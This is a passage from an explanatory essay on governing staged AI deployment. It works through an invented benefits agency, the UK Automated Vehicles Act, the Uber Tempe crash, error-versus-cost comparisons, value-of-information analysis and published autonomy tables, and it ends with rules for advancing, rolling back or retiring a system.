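Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the Tempe problem more directly by settling in advance who is responsible for the driving. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching it or the road in case they need to step in. Before the government will authorise the car, a company must take responsibility for how it drives.

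The person in the driving seat is then called the user-in-charge. Prosecutors can't charge her with offences such as speeding or running a red light if the car was driving itself. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insuring the car, and she has to take over when the car signals her to. The car must give her enough time to do so, and she loses the immunity if she ignores the signal. When a car travels with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

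The Act also lets the authorities fine the company, order it to correct a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It makes withholding safety information a crime, which would matter in a case like Cruise's. Under an earlier act from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. This is much easier for the victim than proving a software defect.

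The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because Uber's test car needed constant monitoring and so could not have qualified as self-driving. But a company could not sell such a car as self-driving and leave its owner to answer for the software's mistakes.

The invented agency could adopt a similar rule for its staff. It would assign every claim to either the system or a named caseworker, and no caseworker would face discipline over a claim assigned to the system.

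The Act became law in May 2024, but on the government's timetable the immunity doesn't protect anyone yet. The authorisation scheme can't start until the government has written the detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government was aiming to start the scheme in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

### What the adopter has to set up

Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred, so the agency needs its own arrangements beforehand, some of them before the silent trial.

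| Arrangement | Essential from | What later stages add |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on access and updates | Before the silent trial | Help with appeals and lawsuits, and payment for harm from faulty versions |
| A named owner | The silent trial | Before full replacement, a second official outside the team who can also stop the system |
| Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed | The silent trial | The reviewer's reading time and reasons in advisory mode; the reason for each deferral under conditional deployment |
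| Independent evaluation | The silent trial, by the agency's panel | Auditors from outside the agency before conditional deployment |
| Notice to those affected | The advisory pilot | A statement of whether anyone read the file before the decision |
| Appeal to someone who did not rely on the system | The advisory pilot | A duty to look for similar cases |
| Incident reporting | The advisory pilot | Rules that suspend the system automatically |
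| Insurance | Conditional deployment | Higher limits as the system decides more claims |

The contract comes first because the agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. If the developer then refuses access for testing, the agency can still choose another.

The owner should be one official, named in the approval, who can stop the system without anyone's permission. That person should not also be responsible for the savings the system is meant to produce. At Uber, the head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe.

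For each claim, the log should record the file exactly as the system received it, the software version and settings, the output and its confidence score, who saw the output, and the final decision, so that the agency can run the claim again. The agency's change plan has the developer keep each old version for a year after an update, which is long enough to undo a bad update but too short for rerunning older claims. Under the EU directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. Where those rules apply, the contract should require the developer to store a sealed copy of each version for ten years.

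Logs do little good if nobody reads them until something goes wrong, as happened with Uber's recordings. In advisory mode, the agency could have supervisors check a random 1 per cent of reviews, or two each working day, to see whether caseworkers had opened the evidence.

The notice should tell the claimant that a system recommended or made the decision, and how to ask for a person to decide the case again. Otherwise, someone who gets a baffling refusal has no reason to suspect a software fault. Whoever hears the appeal should not see the system's answer, whether the system only advised or made the decision itself.

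Incident reports should cover near misses, such as a wrong refusal that a caseworker noticed just before the letter went out. Staff will report few of their own mistakes if doing so can get them fired. Uber asked its drivers to report themselves and each other for breaking its rules, but drivers were supposed to be fired for using a phone at the wheel. The agency should keep its safety investigations separate from discipline, as the NTSB does, except where someone acted deliberately or hid what happened.

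Insurance matters most when one fault repeats. If the system wrongly refused everyone with a rare illness, and those people made up 1% of its claims, random audits could easily miss the pattern for a year. By then, 300 people would have been wrongly refused. An insurer might treat all the refusals as one event and cap its total payment, so the agency should check that the cap would cover a loss of that size. A government agency that pays its own losses needs a reserve instead. In medicine or transport, where the first serious error can kill someone, insurance is essential even for an advisory pilot.

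### Can anyone answer for an opaque system?

An organisation answers for a decision by giving reasons that other people can check. Nobody can give the reasons behind an opaque system's output, so it seems that nobody can use such a system accountably. The usual reply is that people often give unreliable reasons too, and courts and employers still hold them accountable.

After the crash, for example, Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's control tablet. But the phone had been streaming throughout the trip, and the tablet had recorded no input from her around the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at work messages on another phone. She had a strong motive to give a favourable account, however, so her case is weak evidence of how well people explain routine decisions.

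An appeal judge can check a caseworker's stated reason against the file, even if that reason is a poor guide to what influenced the decision. The judge can't do this when an opaque system gives only a refusal.

In some ways, though, the system is easier to examine than the caseworker. The agency can replace the handwritten letter with a typed copy and see whether the answer changes. This wouldn't work with a caseworker, who would remember the claim. The agency can also change the claimant's sex on 1,000 closed files and count how many answers change. These tests show how the system behaves on particular files and are useful evidence of a fault or bias, but they don't supply a reason for refusing anyone.

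An institution can use an opaque system accountably if somebody can justify each contested decision without it. This is possible for disability claims, because a caseworker can read the file and apply the rules. It is much harder when the decision depends on a prediction. If a judge jails a defendant because an opaque score predicts he will reoffend, nobody can check that prediction against the file, and the judge may have no other reason to jail him. This supports the Wisconsin court's demand for independent reasons, although a judge could still write them after the score had influenced her.

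By the same standard, the agency's position gets weaker if it replaces its caseworkers. It could still pay compensation and switch the system off, but it would need reserve staff with enough time and skill to re-decide every contested refusal. If 25,000 of its 50,000 decisions a year were refusals and one in five of those claimants asked for reasons, that would be 5,000 claims a year, which would take about 8,000 hours at the staff's present average of 1.6 hours a claim.

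## Comparing the pathways: a worked choice

The invented agency used its silent trial and advisory pilot to get an error rate for every pathway, but it has not yet compared the pathways' costs. In this example, a staff decision costs $60 and a system output costs $2, with the cost of audits left out for now.

| | Wrong decisions a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 4,000 | $3.0m |
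| Advisory mode | 3,800 | $3.1m |
| Conditional deployment | 3,400 | $1.3m |
| Full replacement | 4,000 | $0.1m |

Under conditional deployment, the system has to read all 50,000 claims to find the ones it is confident about, which costs $0.1m. Staff then decide the other 20,000 for $1.2m.

Conditional deployment makes fewer mistakes than either present practice or advisory mode and costs less than half as much. The agency would need a reason from outside the table, such as a legal ban, to prefer one of those two. Full replacement saves another $1.2m but makes 600 more mistakes than conditional deployment, so conditional deployment is better if a wrong decision costs more than $2,000. If the benefit were worth $1,000 a month, a claimant who waited four months for a successful appeal would go without $4,000 in the meantime, and one who never appealed could lose far more.

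The $2,000 break-even is quite uncertain, because the system is probably anywhere from 1 to 5 percentage points worse than staff on the harder claims. Full replacement could therefore add 200 to 1,000 mistakes, which would put the break-even anywhere from $6,000 down to $1,200. The flat $60 also understates the cost of conditional deployment, because staff keep the claims that take longest. If $60 is the average for all claims, a harder one costs about $94, conditional deployment costs about $2.0m, and the break-even rises to about $3,100.

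### Adding a fault

The table assumes the system keeps working as it did in the trial. Suppose instead that it has a 20 per cent chance each year of developing a fault that raises its error rate by 18 percentage points. Under conditional deployment, audits find the fault after one month, during which the system decides 2,500 claims. Under full replacement, nobody audits, and the fault lasts six months, during which the system decides 25,000 claims.

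The expected number of extra mistakes is the chance of the fault times the number of claims affected times the rise in the error rate. That gives 0.2 × 2,500 × 0.18 = 90 a year for conditional deployment and 0.2 × 25,000 × 0.18 = 900 for full replacement. The gap in total expected mistakes between the two grows from 600 to 1,410, and the break-even falls to about $850.

Most of that fall comes from assuming that nobody audits a fully automated system. With the same monthly audits, the expected number of extra mistakes under full replacement would be 150 instead of 900, and the break-even would be about $1,800. Auditing 125 claims a month takes 3,000 readings a year, which cost $180,000 at $60 each. Under full replacement, the audits would cost $240 for each mistake prevented, so an agency that could afford the system would have little excuse for skipping them.

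The 20 per cent is also a guess. Without audits of the replacement, the break-even would be about $1,500 if the chance were 5 per cent and about $540 if it were 40 per cent. Conditional deployment is still the best choice in all these versions if a wrong decision costs $4,000.

### What testing first is worth

This comparison relies on what the agency learned from its trial. The agency knew much less when the developer made its offer. Suppose there was then a 30 per cent chance that the system would get 10 per cent of its confident claims wrong rather than 2 per cent. Conditional deployment of the worse system would lead to 5,800 mistakes a year, 3,000 by the system and 2,800 by staff.

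| Mistakes a year | If the system is good (70%) | If it is bad (30%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present practice | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Deploy conditionally at once | 3,400 | 5,800 | 4,120 |
| Test first, then choose | 3,400 | 4,000 | 3,580 |

Immediate deployment is worse than carrying on as before, even though the system is probably good. Without a test, the agency's best choice would therefore be to carry on, so the test would prevent an expected 4,000 − 3,580 = 420 mistakes a year. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better you can expect to do by choosing once you know the truth than by making the best choice you can now.

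Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, apply the idea to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors would use it to decide who needs more aggressive treatment. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model did slightly better than treating everyone aggressively. But treating everyone aggressively did better in 24 per cent of the thousands of new samples the researchers drew from those 500 patients. Settling the question would be worth the equivalent of one more correctly treated patient in every 2,000, or about 400 of the more than 800,000 heart attack cases in the United States each year.

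A real trial gives imperfect information. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) calculates what a study of a given size is worth. At the invented agency, a test of 100 confident claims that allows up to five errors would avoid about 380 of the 420 mistakes, because error rates of 2 per cent and 10 per cent are easy to tell apart. But a system with a true error rate of 5 per cent, which is worse than the staff's 4 per cent, would pass the same test about six times in ten, so the agency still needs its larger trial.

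The case for testing first is weaker than it looks, because the 4,120 figure was calculated as if the agency would leave a bad system running all year. With the monthly audit in place, a 10 per cent error rate would set off the alarm in the first month about 97 per cent of the time. Staff would then take the claims back, and the expected total for the year would be about 3,630 mistakes. Testing first with a two-month silent trial would delay a good system, which adds about 70 expected mistakes, for a first-year total of 3,650. On these numbers alone, the agency would do about equally well by launching with audits or testing first.

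The silent trial is still the better choice. If the system is bad, an immediate launch gives about 250 people a wrong decision in its first month, compared with about 100 if staff decided those claims. The agency would be experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. The audit also helps only if the agency has kept enough caseworkers to take the claims back. Otherwise the result would be much closer to 4,120.

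*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, makes this irreversibility central. A company that deploys now pays a cost it can't recover, and how later progress in AI affects it depends on how it built the system. A company that runs a pilot pays less, learns how the technology works in its own organisation, and can still decide against deployment. A company that waits keeps every option open but doesn't learn how the technology would work there. The model compares only profits, so it leaves out harm to claimants, but the agency's five-year contract and lost staff are similar sunk costs.

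### What the totals leave out

A total of 3,400 mistakes could be spread thinly over all claimants or concentrated on a few. For example, half of the system's 600 mistakes could come from refusing everyone with one rare illness. Staff would have got only about 12 of those 300 claims wrong, but the total would still be 3,400, so an agency that looked only at the table would adopt the system anyway.

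The total also counts a wrong grant and a wrong refusal as equal, which matters for the cautious version of conditional deployment, in which the system may only grant claims. This version would cost $2.2m and lead to 3,700 mistakes, both higher than for the full version. However, caseworkers would decide the 15,000 claims that the full version would confidently refuse. At the system's 2 per cent error rate, 300 of those refusals would be wrong. When the agency tested caseworkers on the system's known mistakes without showing them its advice, they got a quarter wrong, so they might refuse about 75 of the 300. They would get about 600 of the 15,000 wrong overall, and the other 525 would be wrong grants.

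The cautious version therefore prevents about 225 wrong refusals a year, but it adds 525 wrong grants and costs $0.9m more. If a wrong grant costs $2,000, the trade is worthwhile once a wrong refusal costs more than about $8,700. People will accept it if they think wrong refusals often cause claimants to lose their homes, but not if they think most claimants get their money back within weeks. The estimate of 225 is rough because it comes from only 20 files.

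The table cannot account for rights. British law, for example, lets people have a human review a significant decision that a machine made alone. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says that the reviewer must be able to change the decision. It also distinguishes this right from human involvement before the decision. If one in five refused claimants asked for a review, as assumed earlier, the reviews would cost $180,000 a year under conditional deployment and $300,000 under full replacement, which hardly affects the comparison. But if the law forbids automated refusals, the agency should rule out the options that rely on them, however much they would save, before it compares the rest.

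Irreversible harm needs similar treatment. An average cost of $4,000 per mistake could mean that 1,000 people each lose $4,000, or that 999 lose very little and one dies. Where a single mistake could be fatal, the adopter should first choose which cases the system may never decide alone, then calculate costs for the others.

### Published decision tables

Several published schemes don't require such calculations. The user rates a task on a few scales and looks up how much autonomy to give the AI. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, is a detailed example. Its scales cover how well defined the task is, how easy the output is to verify, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that kind of task so far.

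The answer is one of four tiers. In tier 1, a person does the work with some help from AI. In tier 2, a person reviews every output before anyone uses it. In tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, and in tier 4 the system works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. These are five of the table's seven rows:

| Task and track record | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
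|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Moderately defined and verifiable, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Moderately defined and verifiable, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

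Deciding disability claims has high consequences. The task rates as medium on the first two scales because the rules are fairly clear but the files are messy, and a panel can verify an answer only with effort. After the trial and the pilot, the system's record is perhaps "established". That puts the agency in tier 1. Even the best possible ratings would raise it only to tier 2, which is advisory mode.

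Under this table, no amount of evidence would allow the agency to move to conditional deployment. By the agency's own figures, stopping at advisory mode would lead to 400 more mistakes and $1.8m in extra costs a year. The table includes the AI's performance but not the staff's error rate, so the agency can't use it to identify cases where human review makes decisions worse.

The bottom row bars an unproven system from high-consequence tasks, and Bara also requires evidence for each promotion to come from a lower tier. Taken literally, these rules would prevent the agency from ever starting. A silent trial solves this because it produces evidence without anyone using the output.

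Rating grants separately would give the agency a more permissive answer. A wrong grant arguably has medium consequences, and some claims are clear-cut enough to count as well defined and easy to verify. With a mature record, those grants would qualify for tier 3, conditional deployment with audits.

Other schemes could give the agency different answers. Zheng and colleagues' ExxonMobil procedure lets a system at its third level act without approval if its actions are reversible or the company can limit the harm. The agency could argue that audits and quick appeals meet that condition, though a claimant who has spent months without income might disagree. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, mainly uses the probability and severity of harm. It leaves the organisation to calculate both, so the agency would have to decide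 whether a 2 per cent error rate counts as a low probability.

People often complain that these tables lack thresholds. Ashley Casovan, who worked on Canada's directive on automated decisions, told a parliamentary committee that people using it had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet". According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, nobody had developed one.

The tables do have the advantage that anyone can use them. The invented agency had to pay a panel to decide 3,500 claims again before it could fill in its own figures, and most organisations will not do that. For an adopter that has measured nothing, a rule that stops it at advisory mode is a sensible default. Once it has good local evidence, that should count for more than the table. Bara describes the framework's thresholds as reasoned estimates and has not tested the framework in the field.

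Such a table may be more useful for deciding how much testing a system needs. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposal for evaluating generative AI in companies, rates a system's autonomy on five levels and consequence on four, and uses both ratings to set how intensively to evaluate it. Under this scheme, a tool that helps with high-stakes documents would get thorough testing even if it "only drafts" them, and so would the agency's advisory pilot.

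### Rules for moving forward, back or out

The agency should write its rules for every move before the silent trial begins, while nobody yet has a result to defend.

| Stage | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system meets the limits for wrong grants and wrong refusals, overall and in each group tested | The developer changes the system, which restarts the count |
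| Advisory pilot | On the claims it would decide, the top of the interval for the system's error rate is below the staff's rate, and the law allows automated decisions | Staff make more mistakes with the advice than without it |
| Conditional deployment | The system also does at least as well as staff on the claims it would take over, and the fallback has passed a test | An audit sets off the alarm, the system changes without notice, the rules for the benefit change, or too few staff remain to take claims back |
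| Full replacement | There is no further stage | Any of the above happens, or the reserve staff fail a switch-off week |

The agency passes the test in the second row, because the upper end of the interval for the system's error rate is 3.1 per cent on claims where it is confident, and staff get 4 per cent wrong. It fails the test in the third row, because the system is still worse than staff on the harder claims.

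A named official should have to approve any move forward, but a move back should need no approval. Bara has a similar rule: promotion takes three to eight review cycles, while any team member can trigger a demotion. Bara also demotes a system immediately after any critical error, which would not work here. Even a system with a 2 per cent error rate would make about 50 wrong decisions a month at the agency, and if a wrong refusal counted as critical, the system would probably not last a week. An office with this many cases needs limits on error rates, and should reserve immediate demotion for errors that must never happen, such as refusing a terminally ill claimant.

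An organisation can move back without switching the whole system off. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) defines three states between "deployable" and "blocked", so an organisation can restrict or reassess a system before blocking it. For example, the agency could return only the handwritten files to staff.

The same framework also combines several measures into one score, which is riskier than setting separate limits for each kind of error. The score is a weighted average of four terms for differences between groups, disagreement between fairness measures, and sensitivity to the chosen threshold. With equal weights, a system could miss qualifying people 40 percentage points more often in one group than in another and still score 0.9 out of 1. The formula also has no term for overall accuracy, so a system that was equally bad for everyone could get a perfect score. Alsayed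 does not intend the score to replace other measures, but a busy manager might use it that way.

The agency should drop the system altogether if the developer refuses access for testing, if two attempts to repair the same fault fail, if the agency can no longer pay for the panel, or if a simple model that people can read does as well. It should not wait for the contract to end in any of these cases, so the contract has to allow it to leave early.

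### Pilots that become permanent

A sceptic could accept all these rules and still expect the agency to ignore them. Dane County kept using its risk score for years after the trial ended, even though no one had yet published the final results. Bara warns that organisations under pressure keep handing more work to AI, and that checks on reviewers may be the first thing they drop.

The agency's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a backlog leads a manager to lower the confidence threshold, so that the system decides 70 per cent of claims instead of 60. In the earlier example, the system does better than staff on those extra claims, so total mistakes fall to 3,300. The next step looks just as attractive, even though the system is wrong on about 20 per cent of the remaining claims and staff on about 15 per cent. Each further tenth of all claims handed to the system saves $300,000 a year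 and adds about 230 mistakes on average. After three such steps, the system decides every claim without anyone having approved full replacement.

The savings will show up in the next budget, but nobody will see the mistakes unless the panel looks for them. Any increase in coverage should therefore need a new approval, based on the claims it would add. The Government of Canada has a similar rule, which requires departments to review and update their impact assessment on a regular schedule and when a system's functions or scope change.

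Calling something a pilot should not exempt it from the rules either. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft would treat a system as in production once it affects real clients, even during beta testing. Under that definition, the invented agency's advisory pilot would count as production, while its silent trial would still be a test. This boundary is better than the American exemption for pilots because it depends on whether the system affects claimants, not on what the agency calls the project.

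Stopping a pilot on its end date unless an official renews it also makes drift harder, because the official must at least read the results and sign the renewal.

### Whether staging denies people a better service

The opposite complaint is that this caution hurts claimants. If the system really is wrong on only 2 per cent of the claims it is confident about, each month without conditional deployment leads to 50 avoidable mistakes. The delay also keeps people waiting for answers they could have had in minutes. The same argument applies to driverless cars, where the harm from delay is lost lives.

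The complaint fails for the silent trial because the agency couldn't have known beforehand whether its system was good or bad. Two months of testing allows about 100 mistakes that a good system would have prevented, while a year of using a bad one causes 1,800 more mistakes than present practice.

The six-month advisory pilot is harder to defend. By then the agency already had good evidence that the system beat its staff on claims where it was confident. Compared with going straight to conditional deployment, the pilot led to about 250 more mistakes and cost about $0.9m more. It did show that staff reviews make decisions on those claims worse, which matters if the alternative was to keep the reviews forever. But an agency that was legally free and ready to automate could have let the system grant the confident claims under audit while it tested the advice on the others. Different kinds of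 claim can be at different stages at the same time.

The agency can also repair some of the harm from waiting by rerunning the claims that staff refused during the trial and pilot, as it would after an update. People wrongly refused would still have gone months without the money, but they would not need to know they could appeal.
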